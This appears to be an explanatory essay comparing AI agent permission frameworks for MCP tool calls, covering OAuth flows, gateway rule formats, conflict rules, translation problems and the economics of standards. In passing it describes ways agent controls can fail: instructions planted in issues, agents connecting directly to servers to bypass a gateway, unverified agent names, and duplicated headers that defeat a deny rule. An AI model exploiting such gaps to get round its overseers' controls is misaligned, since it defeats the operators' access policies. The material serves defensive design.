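# Will AI agent permission systems converge through the market or through agreed standards?

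## What is an agent permission framework, and what would convergence mean?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a person or an organisation with limited supervision. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email, querying a database or merging code. An agent permission framework is a system for writing and enforcing rules about which agent may make which tool calls. Several frameworks now exist, and a rule written for one will generally not work in another.

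Most of them attach to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol through which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. Anthropic created MCP and opened it to everyone in November 2024, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between that month and February 2026. MCP gave these tools a common way to receive calls, but no common way for their owners to specify who may make them.

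### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to open a pull request on GitHub, which proposes a change to a shared codebase for colleagues to review before it is merged. The developer types the request into a host, the application that runs the agent. The host creates a separate Model Context Protocol (MCP) client for each server it connects to and, according to the MCP site, is responsible for handling the user's consent. Here, the client talks to GitHub's MCP server, which offers functions for reading, opening and merging pull requests. The call to open the pull request will change the code repository.

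Before the agent can do much, the client normally needs a token. MCP takes this part from OAuth, the standard protocol by which a user lets an application use an account without handing over the password. The draft standard, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), defines an access token as a credential that represents a specific set of access attributes, such as scope and lifetime. A scope is a text label for a kind of access, for example `files:read`. The current rules for MCP, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), give the sequence, which in outline runs as follows:

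1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the HTTP status code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The refusal should also list the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and states which MCP server it wants to reach.
3. The user signs in and approves, and the authorization server sends a code back through the browser.
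4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches that token to every later request.

The sign-in proves who the user is, and the approval grants the client some authority. Neither act concerns any particular pull request.

Next the client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The language model picks a tool, and the client sends the call with the tool's name, the arguments and the token. At this point the host may show the user a confirmation prompt. The rules on the Model Context Protocol site require hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

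Many organisations place a proxy, called a gateway, between the client and the server to check each tool call against policy. Security engineers divide this work between a decision point, which computes whether to allow the call, and an enforcement point, which lets the call through or blocks it. In the arrangement that agentgateway (2026) describes, the gateway is the enforcement point. A separate policy system receives details of who is asking, in what role, and for which resource and action, then returns "allow" or "deny". Smaller products put both functions in one program. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, clients copy the tool's name into an HTTP header, as the tool vendor Arcade explains, and a server can mark individual arguments to be copied too, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Gateways of either kind can therefore check which tool an agent is calling, and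 sometimes which region or database, without opening the body of the message.

The call now reaches the server, which must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it specifically for this MCP server. An expired or invalid token gets another 401. A valid token with too few scopes gets a 403, which should name the scopes that the operation needs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude then asks the user for consent again, this time for broader access.

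If the call passes, the server runs the function and the repository changes. If the account belongs to another company, the server needs a second credential to reach it, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules bar servers from accepting or passing along tokens meant for anyone else. A bad call can do no more than that second credential allows. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on MCP, advises limiting the server's token to what the server's tools need. It also advises the server's operator to check on every call that the caller owns the resource being accessed.

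All of this applies only to servers that the client reaches over HTTP, and even there authorization is optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should skip the token sequence and take its credentials from the local environment. The host's prompt may be the only check on such a server.

### Why permission to connect does not settle the tools

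A tool-level permission is a rule that applies to a particular tool, or to particular arguments or resources of that tool, rather than to the whole server. A lesson on the training site iximiuz Labs demonstrates this with GitHub's own hosted server. A caller connects through Pomerium, an access proxy, then opens a pull request and merges it, because no policy yet covers individual tools. The student next writes a rule that blocks only `merge_pull_request`, and later replaces it with a list that permits only named read-only tools and so blocks every change.

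Surapani and colleagues describe the distinction in the older terms of access control. Authentication establishes identity, while authorization determines whether policy, consent and delegated authority cover the requested action. An agent may therefore hold a valid token and still request an action it isn't authorized to take. They argue that systems should check authorization at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

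Scopes can partly do this job. A server can require a different scope for each tool, and can even determine the required scopes from the arguments of the call. The July 2026 rules also let it list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The server's developer decides whether to do any of this. The Model Context Protocol rules on tools require servers to "implement proper access controls" but don't specify what form those controls should take. Scopes also lack a common vocabulary. Under OAuth's grammar, which the reference site Datacadamia reproduces, each authorization server defines its own strings, so two servers may use unrelated labels for the same access, or the same label for different access.

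Scopes are also coarse. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft addressed to the group that maintains OAuth, describes an assistant that plans a picnic and holds the scope `parks.book`. The scope shows that the assistant may book parks in principle, but not that the user agreed to Sunnyvale Park on a particular date for $25. A standard scope is either present or absent, and cannot by itself include a spending limit or an hourly quota.

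Another weakness is that the token sequence identifies a user and a client program, but not which agent is acting. Several agents can share one client, and Chen and colleagues find no standard OAuth field that marks a request as coming from an agent. One gateway, agent-mcp-gateway, addresses this by having each agent send its own name with every call. The operator writes the name into the agent's instructions, but sending it does not prove the agent's identity. The project's documentation, PyPI's *Agent MCP Gateway*, lists impersonation among the security risks.

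### Three levels of convergence

People who say that permission systems will "converge" may mean any of three things, and the difference matters to anyone who has to move rules from one system to another.

Architectures converge when products check permissions in the same place, and this has partly happened already. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes a gateway that applies central policies to agents' traffic, including traffic to MCP servers. *Agent Gateway*, from the identity vendor Ping Identity, sits in front of MCP servers and intercepts every agent call. The small open-source projects use the same design, so an engineer who knows one of these products will find the others familiar.

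Convergence of format means agreement on how people write rules and how programs write requests. MCP has achieved this for requests, so a call to a weather service and a call to a payroll system have the same fields in the same places. Rule formats still differ between projects. The agent-mcp-gateway project keeps its rules in JSON, grouped by agent into "allow" and "deny" blocks. AgentGate, a similar gateway listed in Glama's directory, reads its rules from an ordered list in YAML, a different text format.

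Two permission systems share a format if both can read the same rules. They have converged in meaning only if they return the same decision for every set of rules and every call that the format can express.

The same two rules can produce opposite decisions in agent-mcp-gateway and AgentGate, although both are gateways that refuse calls by default and would look alike on an architecture diagram. If the first rule allows an agent every tool whose name begins with `database_` and the second denies it `database_query`, both rules apply when the agent calls `database_query`. Each product has a conflict rule that determines which permission prevails. In agent-mcp-gateway, explicit denials outrank everything else, so the gateway blocks the call. In AgentGate, the first matching rule wins, so the gateway allows it.

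Defaults can mislead in the same way. agent-mcp-gateway denies access by default, but an entry that allows an agent to use a server without listing any tools grants every tool on that server. Another system could treat the same entry as permission only to connect. Tool names can also be ambiguous, because MCP guarantees that they are unique only within one server. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, a rule that allows "search" could refer to either one.

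A market can therefore reach the first level and stop well short of the third. Customers can see whether a product has a gateway, but they are unlikely to notice its conflict rule until two of their own rules conflict, so sellers have less reason to make that rule match other products. A shared format without a shared meaning may even be worse than no shared format, because an administrator sees an error message when a file fails to load but gets no warning when it loads and produces different decisions.

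### Market selection and intentional standardisation

Market selection is convergence that results from separate adoption choices, without prior agreement. Each developer picks the gateway that suits the job, one product becomes dominant, and the others copy its rules or disappear. Intentional standardisation is convergence on a specification that several parties negotiate and agree to implement. Few real cases are purely one or the other, because a committee's specification still needs people to adopt it, and a product that wins in the market often gets a standards committee afterwards.

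MCP is an example of the second kind. One company designed it, other companies adopted it, and it later passed to the Agentic AI Foundation. SynapBus, which makes software for agents, took the transfer as a sign that the protocol was permanent. The market largely chose MCP over its rivals, and a shared institution then became responsible for later changes. MCP therefore falls somewhere in the middle of the range, and its position shifted when its ownership changed.

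MCP's authorization rules name ten existing OAuth and OpenID specifications and adopt a subset of their features. This makes the rules in effect a profile, a document that narrows the options of existing standards for one use. Tabata (2026), *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writing for the foundation, stresses that the latest changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. So although MCP spread through adoption, committees had negotiated much of its authorization design years earlier, for other purposes.

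### The question as SynapBus put it

The choice between convergence through the market and through agreed standards comes from SynapBus' article *Unix Had rwxd. MCP Has Chaos* (21 March 2026). It responded to three incompatible permission frameworks, Wombat, ScopeGate and agent-mcp-gateway, which appeared that month, supposedly in a single week. The article predicts that the field will converge either way. It says organic market selection would be "slow, messy" and would leave "a trail of incompatible deployments", while intentional standardisation would be faster but would require the community to agree on trade-offs.

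The article does little to test its claims that permission systems will converge and that agreed standards would get them there faster than the market. In its historical parallels, operating-system permissions and network firewalls, competing designs converged slowly, and it gives no example of a standards effort that finished sooner. Convergence may also differ by level, since gateways could become uniform in months while conflict rules stay divided for years.

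Some of the article's other details also need correcting. The single week is doubtful, because a sample status report in agent-mcp-gateway's documentation on PyPI has timestamps from 30 October 2025, which suggests that the project was under way months earlier. The article describes that gateway as applying the first rule that matches, but according to its documentation, denials take priority. The statement that MCP is "largely silent on authorization" is too strong, since the revision then in force, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), already contained an optional authorization procedure for servers reached over HTTP. It would be accurate to say that MCP had no common way to express which agent may call which tool under what conditions.

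SynapBus also has an interest in the answer. It makes messaging software that agents use to coordinate their work, and its home page, SynapBus' *Build Your Agent Network*, offers the product for free. The directory MCP.so lists its licence as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence, so the company's stake is in adoption more than in licence fees. The article closes by recommending SynapBus's own access control as a starting point. It predicts that this design, which gives each agent a separate key and sets permissions on each channel, will be easy to map onto whatever standard emerges. It acknowledges that the design does not control which tools an agent may call on someone else's server. Still, a standard built around identities for individual agents would benefit SynapBus, just as one built around gateways would benefit the companies that sell them.

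## How do the existing frameworks differ, and can their rules be translated?

Incompatible permission frameworks would be a small problem if a program could translate the rules of one into the rules of another. A company could pick whichever gateway suited it and switch later, without anyone agreeing on a standard in advance. A translation is faithful if the new rules give the same decision as the old ones for every possible tool call. This is a weaker requirement than convergence of meaning, because the two sets of rules can look quite different as long as their decisions match.

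Wombat, ScopeGate, agent-mcp-gateway, agentgateway and GitHub's gh-aw-mcpg show how far rules can be translated from one framework to another. They differ in what a rule applies to, what happens when no rule applies, and which rule prevails when several apply. Two commentaries from March 2026 compared some of these projects, but the projects' own documentation contradicts both on several points.

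### What a rule applies to

Wombat, an open-source proxy, attaches permissions to resources such as a repository or a branch. The owner writes a list of grants, each pairing a path with a four-character mode: `r` for read, `w` for write, `x` for execute and `d` for delete, with a hyphen in place of any missing permission. Before checking a call, the proxy has to work out which path and letter it involves. Wombat's README says it does this with a lookup table for each server. A call to `push_files` with the argument `branch: "main"` becomes a write on `github/org/repo/main`. Wombat then applies the most specific grant that covers the path, so a grant for `main` outranks one for the whole repository. If no grant covers the path, Wombat denies the call.

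Wombat comes with tables for eight servers, including GitHub, Slack and Postgres, and users can write their own. A table can turn any argument of a call into part of a path, so an owner could limit a mail tool to addresses at one company. But there is no obvious way to express a spending limit or a time-of-day restriction in a path.

The March commentaries describe a different product from the one in Wombat's README. In the article by SynapBus, each tool has its own permission bits, and each agent has a role that sets them. Dumbris, in *chmod for AI Agents*, takes `r` as permission to discover a tool, `x` as permission to call it without changing anything, and `d` as permission to do something destructive. Dumbris concludes that the bits cannot constrain a tool's arguments. Yet the leading example in Wombat's README does constrain an argument, because it allows `push_files` on a feature branch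 and denies it on `main`. The README also has no roles. An agent's name appears only in the log and not in any grant, so two agents that share one Wombat process have the same permissions.

ScopeGate uses much simpler permissions. The owner connects a service such as Gmail, creates an endpoint for an agent, and selects the actions the endpoint will offer. The endpoint's address contains a secret key, and an agent that connects there can use only the selected actions. The ScopeGate (2026) documentation lists twelve permissions, four each for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, with labels such as `gmail:send_email`. Owners can't write denials or wildcards, so two permissions can never conflict.

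ScopeGate's documented permission labels have no hierarchy, and it uses OAuth for its own connection to Google. Both commentaries instead describe it as a system of hierarchical scopes inside an agent's OAuth token, where `tools:*` would grant every tool. At the launch, *ScopeGate* (jetbootsmaker, 2026) offered folder-specific limits and rate limits. The project's database stores a rate limit for each endpoint, but none of the twelve permissions names a folder.

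In agent-mcp-gateway, a rule names an agent, a server and a tool, with wildcards such as `get_*` or `*_user`. PyPI gives the full order in which the gateway applies its rules:

1. denials that name the tool exactly
2. denials by wildcard
3. permissions that name the tool exactly
4. permissions by wildcard
5. the implied grant of all tools on a server for which the owner listed none
6. the default, which is to deny

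SynapBus called agent-mcp-gateway the most powerful of its three frameworks and printed a sample policy with a time window and an approval channel. The documented rule format has neither, and rate limiting is still only planned. Rules also can't refer to arguments, which makes them less expressive than Wombat's in that respect.

Agentgateway's rules are conditions written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for true-or-false expressions. An example in agentgateway's *MCP authorization* is `jwt.sub == "test-user" && mcp.tool.name == "add"`, which lets one user, identified by a signed token, call one tool. Agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* describes three kinds of condition. The gateway first rejects a request if any "deny" condition is true, then if any "require" condition is false. A request that clears both checks passes if at least one "allow" condition is true or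 if the owner has written none.

In agentgateway, whether a request is allowed by default depends on which rules the owner has written. If there are only "deny" rules, agentgateway allows everything else. Once the owner adds an "allow" rule, it denies anything that no rule allows. Jausovec points out in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* that a list of denials allows any tool the server adds later.

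GitHub's gateway, gh-aw-mcpg, applies its rules to data. GitHub built it for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in sandboxes, and based it on decentralised information flow control, an approach from academic security research. Data carries labels that limit where it may go. A secrecy label records whose private data it is, and an integrity label records how far to trust its origin. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026), a server that the agent reads from can have an "allow-only" policy, which lists repositories and sets a minimum integrity level. A server that the agent writes to has a "write-sink" policy, which lists the secrecy labels it accepts.

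The integrity levels, from highest to lowest, are `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`. A comment by a project member counts as `approved`, and one by an outside contributor as `unapproved`. The gateway removes items below the minimum level before the language model reads them, which gives strangers fewer chances to plant instructions in an issue. Maintainers can adjust the level of individual items. According to GitHub, the gateway first blocks everything from users on a block list, then lowers any item with a "refusal" label, and then raises items from trusted users or with an "approval" label. If the owner sets no minimum, it defaults to `approved` for public repositories, while private ones have no filter. Under GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a plain list of names determines which tools are permitted, and every tool is permitted by default.

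Dumbris thought the agents themselves would have to track these labels, which would be a serious engineering problem for a language model. According to GitHub's documentation, small modules inside the gateway, called guards, track them instead.

Coding agents also have their own permission rules. Wombat's README gives the example `Bash(git push:*)` for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and the text in brackets restricts the command. The rule therefore depends on an argument, although the README classes it as control by tool name. It covers only pushes that go through the shell. An agent that pushes through GitHub's MCP server calls a different tool, so the owner needs another rule for that tool.

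| Framework | A rule applies to | If no rule applies | If rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wombat | a resource path and one of four operations | deny | the most specific path wins |
| ScopeGate | one action of one service, at one endpoint | deny | conflicts cannot arise |
| agent-mcp-gateway | an agent, a server and a tool name | deny | denials win |
| agentgateway | a condition on the caller and the call | allow, unless an "allow" rule exists | denials win |
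| gh-aw-mcpg | repositories and the labels on their data | filter public repositories only | the block list wins, then refusal labels |

### The same policy in each framework

Suppose a company wants to let its coding agent push to feature branches but not to `main`, and post in the team's chat but never include data from private repositories. The branch rule depends on one argument of the current call. The chat rule is harder, because it depends on what the agent has already read and what it puts in the message.

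Wombat can express the branch rule in a few lines:

```json
{
  "umask": "----",
  "grants": [
    { "resource": "github/my-org/my-repo", "mode": "rw--" },
    { "resource": "github/my-org/my-repo/main", "mode": "r---" },
    { "resource": "slack/**", "mode": "rw--" }
  ]
}
```

The `umask` line denies everything that no grant covers. These grants also prevent an agent that may not push to `main` from changing it by merging a pull request, because Wombat classes merging as an `x` operation and no grant here includes `x`. Wombat cannot express the chat rule. If the agent reads a private file and then copies it into a Slack message, Wombat checks the two calls separately and allows both. The owner can prevent this only by withholding one of the two permissions altogether.

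With agentgateway, the owner would first write a short list of permitted tools. The list cannot distinguish branches, because the rules for MCP authorization have no access to arguments. A separate policy on the route, the path that requests take through the gateway, does have access to them. Using the variables that agentgateway's *Variables and functions* lists, the branch rule could read:

```yaml
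authorization:
  rules:
  - require: |
      default(mcp.methodName, "") != "tools/call" ||
      mcp.tool.name != "push_files" ||
      mcp.tool.arguments.branch.startsWith("feature/")
```

The "require" rule lets a request through if it is not a tool call, if it calls a tool other than `push_files`, or if it names a branch that begins with `feature/`. It is stronger than the more natural rule, which would deny pushes where the branch equals `main`. If a call leaves out the branch argument, agentgateway cannot evaluate the condition and treats it as false. The "require" rule then blocks the call, while the deny rule lets the push through, and it may land on `main` if the server uses that branch by default.

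Wombat's README claims that no other MCP permission system can express this branch rule. Agentgateway's current documentation shows that agentgateway can, although an earlier version of the page listed arguments as available only in access logs.

For the chat rule, agentgateway offers guardrails, which can inspect a call's arguments and result. They can also pass a call to an external program, an approach Jausovec recommends for removing secrets from results. Such a program could search each outgoing message for text from private repositories, but someone would have to write it, and it would probably miss a paraphrase. Part of the policy would then be in custom code, which a tool for translating rules could not carry over to another gateway.

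A policy for agent-mcp-gateway can only list tools:

```json
"coder": {
  "allow": {
    "servers": ["github", "slack"],
    "tools": {
      "github": ["get_*", "push_files"],
      "slack": ["slack_post_message"]
    }
  }
}
```

This lets the agent push to every branch, including `main`. Removing `push_files` would block the feature branches too. The developer of the GitHub server could fix this by adding a second tool, say `push_feature_branch`, that cannot push to `main`. Any framework that sets permissions by tool name could then express the branch rule. It still couldn't express the chat rule, for the same reason that Wombat can't.

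ScopeGate cannot express either rule, because its list of services includes neither GitHub nor a chat product. If its developer added a push permission like its existing ones, that permission would cover every branch. Separate endpoints offer a rough substitute for the chat rule. One agent could have an endpoint that reads files and another an endpoint that sends messages, so neither could do both. This works only if the two agents cannot pass text to each other.

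Unlike Wombat's policies, those of gh-aw-mcpg name repositories but not branches, so the owner would have to protect `main` in the repository's own settings. However, gh-aw-mcpg is the only one of the five with rules that connect an earlier read to a later write. Data from the private repository carries the label `private:my-org/my-repo`. If the owner leaves that label off the chat server's list of accepted labels, the gateway blocks the post.

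Even this does not match the policy exactly. The gateway compares the chat server's list with the agent's labels, not with the message's content, so an agent that has read private code could not post "the build has finished", although the company's policy permits that. The protection also appears to depend on the owner naming particular repositories or accounts. For an agent with access to all repositories, GitHub's documentation pairs the setting with a write-sink that accepts every label.

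A Claude Code pattern for shell commands could recognise a feature branch in `git push origin feature/login`. But a bare `git push` normally sends whichever branch is checked out, so the command's text may not show the branch. A command's text also doesn't show where the content of a message came from.

| Framework | Push to feature branches but not `main` | Post to chat but not private data |
|---|---|---|
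| Wombat | yes | no |
| ScopeGate | no | no |
| agent-mcp-gateway | no | no |
| agentgateway | yes, with a rule on the route | only with custom code |
| gh-aw-mcpg | no | partly, because it also blocks harmless posts |
| Claude Code's shell rules | only if the command names the branch | no |

No framework expresses the whole policy in its own rules. A company could run two gateways in sequence, one for branches and one for data, but would then have to keep two sets of rules consistent. If the target framework has no access to the information a rule depends on, a translator can only make the rule stricter or looser, or report that it has failed.

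### When several rules apply to one call

Translation can also go wrong between frameworks that use the same information. Consider three rules, in this order:

1. allow `github.*`
2. deny `github.delete_*`
3. allow `github.delete_branch`

The author probably wants the agent to do anything on GitHub except delete things, with an exception for branches. All three rules match a call to `delete_branch`, and the first two match a call to `delete_repo`. The decisions depend on the conflict rule:

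| Conflict rule | `delete_branch` | `delete_repo` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny takes precedence | deny | deny |
| First match wins | allow | allow |
| Most specific wins | allow | deny |

If denials take precedence, the rule against `delete_*` blocks both calls, despite the exception for branches. If the first match wins, the broad permission at the top allows every call, so the agent can delete an entire repository. The rules do what their author seems to have wanted only under "most specific wins", because the exact name outranks `delete_*`, which outranks `*`.

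Each of these conflict rules is in use. Both agent-mcp-gateway and agentgateway would deny the two calls. AgentGate, which applies the first matching rule, would allow them. Wombat ranks resource paths rather than tool names, but by the same principle it would allow the first call and deny the second. An owner could not write these three rules in ScopeGate, which does not support deny rules.

A translator that knows both conflict rules can sometimes correct for the difference. To move rules from a "most specific" system to a "first match" system, it can sort them from most to least specific: allow `delete_branch`, deny `delete_*`, allow `*`. Both systems then make the same decisions, because each pattern lies entirely within the next. But the patterns `get_*` and `*_user`, which both appear in agent-mcp-gateway's documentation, both match `get_user`, and neither is more specific than the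 other. If one allows the call and the other denies it, the translator needs a further rule to break the tie. Wombat's paths largely avoid this problem because they nest like folders.

Moving the same rules to a system in which denials take precedence is harder. No permission can override a denial in such a system, so the translator has to narrow the denial itself. In agentgateway, the condition `mcp.tool.name.startsWith("delete_") && mcp.tool.name != "delete_branch"` does this exactly. The wildcards in agent-mcp-gateway can't express exceptions, so the translator would have to replace `delete_*` with a list of every deletion tool other than `delete_branch`.

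That list would be correct when the rules were translated, but if GitHub's server later added a tool called `delete_release`, the original rules would deny it and the translated rules would allow it. The translator could instead drop the wildcards and list every permitted tool, but then the translated rules would block any harmless tool the server added later, which the original rules would have allowed. Either way, the two sets of rules would come to allow different tools without anyone having edited them.

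### What a file of rules leaves out

Converting the file is often only part of the work, because a rule may depend on things set up outside it, such as how agents are identified. In agent-mcp-gateway, a rule for an agent called `researcher` applies to any call that gives that name. In agentgateway, the equivalent rule would normally check a signed token, so someone has to issue `researcher` a token before the rule can work. ScopeGate in effect identifies an agent by the address of its endpoint. In Wombat, the owner would have to run a separate copy of the proxy for each agent, with its own file of grants.

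Tool names can also change as a call passes through a gateway. To save space in the model's working memory, agent-mcp-gateway shows each agent only three tools. The agent reaches all other tools through one of these, `execute_tool`, and passes the real tool's name as an argument. If a company put another gateway in front of this one, that gateway would receive each of these calls as `execute_tool`, and its rules about `push_files` would never match.

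How an engine reads its input also affects its decisions. The agentgateway documentation warns about a rule that denies any request whose `x-role` header equals `guest`. If the client sends the header twice, the gateway reads a list of two values instead of a single value, so the comparison is false and the rule doesn't block the request. Another engine might read only the first value and block it. Copying the rule word for word from one engine to the other would not reveal this difference.

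Even a single product may apply a policy differently in two places. GitHub's workflows can run setup steps before the agent starts, and a separate proxy filters the data for those steps. The proxy applies the minimum integrity level and the list of repositories, but not the list of blocked users or the approval and refusal labels, so an issue withheld from the agent can still reach a setup script.

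Finally, two sets of rules that allow and block the same calls can still offer different protection, because rules bind an agent only if it cannot bypass them. According to Wombat's README, an agent could connect directly to the real servers if it knew their addresses. ScopeGate is harder to bypass because it stores the credentials for each service itself and gives the agent only an endpoint.

### How many people use these frameworks

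Wombat, ScopeGate and agent-mcp-gateway appeared over at least four months, not in the single week that SynapBus reported. Glama's directory had a copy of agent-mcp-gateway's PyPI documentation by November 2025. ScopeGate's code repository dates from 15 February 2026 and its announcement from 3 March. Wombat was announced by its developer on 17 March. Dumbris also described three new permission models that month, but counted gh-aw-mcpg instead of agent-mcp-gateway.

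The two smaller projects had attracted very little attention by spring 2026. *Wombat, a Unix-style rwxd permissions for MCP tool calls* (johnchque, 2026), the announcement of the first, received two points and one comment, and the project's listing shows three GitHub stars (a kind of user bookmark). ScopeGate's announcement received one point and no comments, and its repository had 10 stars and three forks (copies made by other developers) in early April. Later figures for ScopeGate could be confused with those of what appears to be a different product with the same name, listed on Glama, which keeps secrets in an encrypted store on the user's machine.

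Stars are a poor measure of use, and these counts date from within weeks of the launches. The figures for gh-aw-mcpg are even harder to interpret. The public index of Go packages lists no other package that imports its April 2026 version, but GitHub distributes the gateway as a container for people to run, so few developers would have a reason to import it.

Wombat and ScopeGate appear to have had very few users, so they probably added little to the incompatible deployments SynapBus warned about. Few organisations would have had to rewrite their rules if either project had changed its format or its conflict rule that spring.

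## What does economics say about markets and committees as routes to a standard?

In the best-known economic model of the choice between markets and committees, committees take longer but settle on a single standard more often, and the extra agreement is worth the delay. The SynapBus article, by contrast, expected an agreed standard for agent permissions to arrive sooner than one left to the market. Whether the model's result holds for permissions depends largely on how much anyone loses when two systems are incompatible.

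### Network effects, switching costs and installed base

A product has a network effect if each user gains when more people adopt it. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes two kinds. The effect is direct in a telephone network, because each new subscriber is another person to call. It is indirect when more users attract more suppliers, as when a popular operating system attracts software developers. A switching cost is what a buyer must spend to move from one seller to another, for instance on retraining staff or converting files. A seller's installed base is the customers who already use its product.

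Network effects can tip a market toward one product. Once buyers expect a product to win, they choose it for that reason, and their choices make the expectation come true. Switching costs tie each buyer individually to a vendor. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, observed that for a company that had written its own software for one maker's computers, switching to another maker could cost far more than the price of the machines. Vendors foresee this and compete hard for the first sale. Suppose a system costs $100 to supply, and the buyer will later pay $50 for an add-on that costs $20 to supply. On Saloner's reasoning, perfect competition pushes the price of the system down to $70, because the vendor expects to make $30 on the add-on.

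Farrell and Klemperer think the early discount usually doesn't fully compensate the buyer for the later overcharge, though in principle it can. They believe incompatibility more often weakens competition and protects established firms, so firms probably choose it too often.

MCP has a strong network effect, since every new server makes it more useful to every client. A permission framework has a much weaker one, because a company's rule file works equally well if no other company uses the format. The benefits of a popular framework are indirect, such as ready-made tables like those Wombat supplies for eight servers, or auditors who already know the syntax. But switching costs can be high, because rules are hard to translate faithfully. Different customers could therefore become locked in to different frameworks, without the market settling on one.

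### Why firms that want compatibility disagree

Even firms that would all gain from a common standard usually prefer their own design. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, give several reasons. A firm with an installed base wants to avoid paying to upgrade it. A firm that is ahead in building one design would lose its lead if the industry chose another. A firm that holds patents earns licence fees if the standard includes them. Firms also disagree about which parts to standardise, because each wants competition in the parts it buys and room to differentiate in the parts it sells. A company that sells gateways, for example, might welcome a common format for agents' identities but resist one for rules.

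Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both adopt its own design, 2 if both adopt the rival's, and 0 if they adopt different ones:

| | Firm B adopts A's design | Firm B adopts B's design |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A adopts A's design | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| Firm A adopts B's design | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Economists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. Both firms do better with either common standard than with incompatible designs. But each gets 1 point more if its own design wins, which is enough to make it push for that design.

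### The committee and the market as games

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways to resolve this conflict. In a committee, firms talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, firms don't communicate explicitly, and they coordinate only if one commits first and the other follows.

The committee is then a war of attrition, which *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) defines as a game in which each of two players chooses when to give in. A player gains less from giving in the longer they wait, but at any moment they do better if the other player gives in first. The market resembles grab-the-dollar, a game in which a player wins by moving first but both lose if they move at the same time.

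Farrell and Saloner found that committees are slower than markets but more likely to achieve coordination, and that they outperform markets even after accounting for the delay. A hybrid, in which two firms negotiate but either may break off and commit to a standard, did better still. The more coordination matters relative to the firms' conflict over which standard to choose, the more the hybrid resembles a pure committee.

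A small example with the payoffs above shows how such results can arise. Time passes in rounds, both firms move at once, and a benefit that arrives one round later is worth 10% less. Neither firm can predict the other, so each acts at random, with probabilities that leave its rival indifferent between the available moves. (If everyone already expected one firm to lead, the other would follow at once and there would be no contest.)

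In the market, each firm commits to its own design with probability *p* in each round. A firm that commits gets 3 if the other waits and 0 if the other commits too, so committing is worth *V* = 3(1 − *p*). A firm that waits gets 2 if the other commits, and otherwise plays again next round, so waiting is worth 2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*. Committing and waiting are worth the same when *p* is about 0.42.

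In the committee, each firm concedes with probability *r*. Conceding is worth 2(1 − *r*) + 0.9*rW*, where *W* is the value of the talks. The second term covers the case in which both concede, so each firm backs the other's design and they go to another round. Holding out is worth 3*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*)*W*. The two values are equal when *r* is about 0.16.

In the hybrid, a firm can commit, concede or keep talking. The probabilities come to about 0.34, 0.10 and 0.56.

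| Route | Average number of rounds | Chance of a common standard | Average value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.5 | 74% | 1.75 |
| Committee | 3.7 | 100% | 1.96 |
| Hybrid | 1.5 | 83% | 1.98 |

The ranking matches the one Farrell and Saloner found. The routes differ because two firms that both hold out lose only a round in a committee but lose compatibility for good in a market. The hybrid beats the committee by very little here, and all three fall well short of the 2.5 that each firm could expect from an immediate coin toss.

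Small changes to the example matter a good deal. If the committee needs two rounds to start, its value drops to 1.59 and the market is the better route. If the loser's payoff falls from 2 to 1, neither firm wants to give way, and the talks last 11 rounds on average instead of 3.7. A committee is most attractive when it can convene quickly and its members do not care too much whose design they adopt.

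Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, argue that the two routes cannot be ranked in general. In their model, payoffs change unpredictably over time, firms cannot recover the cost of adoption, and each firm has its own best moment to act. A firm should negotiate as long as it expects less from insisting on its own standard than from conceding, and commit as soon as insisting is worth more. They find that the two routes have the same expected payoffs in equilibrium, and argue that comparing them by their chance of coordination is not economically meaningful. Their advice suits a young technology, where nobody yet knows which design customers will pay for. It also implies that the same vendor might sensibly sit on a committee one year and promote its own standard the next.

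A market can also fail to leave an inferior standard. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) examines when this happens. It cannot happen if all firms have the same preferences and know it, because each can switch, confident that the others will follow. But if firms are unsure how keen the others are, a firm that mildly favours the change waits for someone else to start. If all of them wait, the old standard survives even though every firm would have gained from switching.

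### How long committees take

David and Monroe (1994) wrote in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information* that the most pervasive theme in criticism of standards bodies was the long interval between assigning a task and publishing a standard. In a 1990 survey by the US National Research Council, which Farrell and Simcoe cite, practitioners saw delay as a major problem. These are opinions, though, and do not establish what causes the delay.

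Simcoe modelled a committee as a series of bargaining rounds and examined how long the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth, took to agree. According to Farrell and Simcoe's summary, delays grew as the internet matured into a commercial platform and firms committed themselves to particular designs. In the example above, delays also grow when the loser's payoff falls. This is a reason to expect slower talks on agent permissions once several vendors have paying customers.

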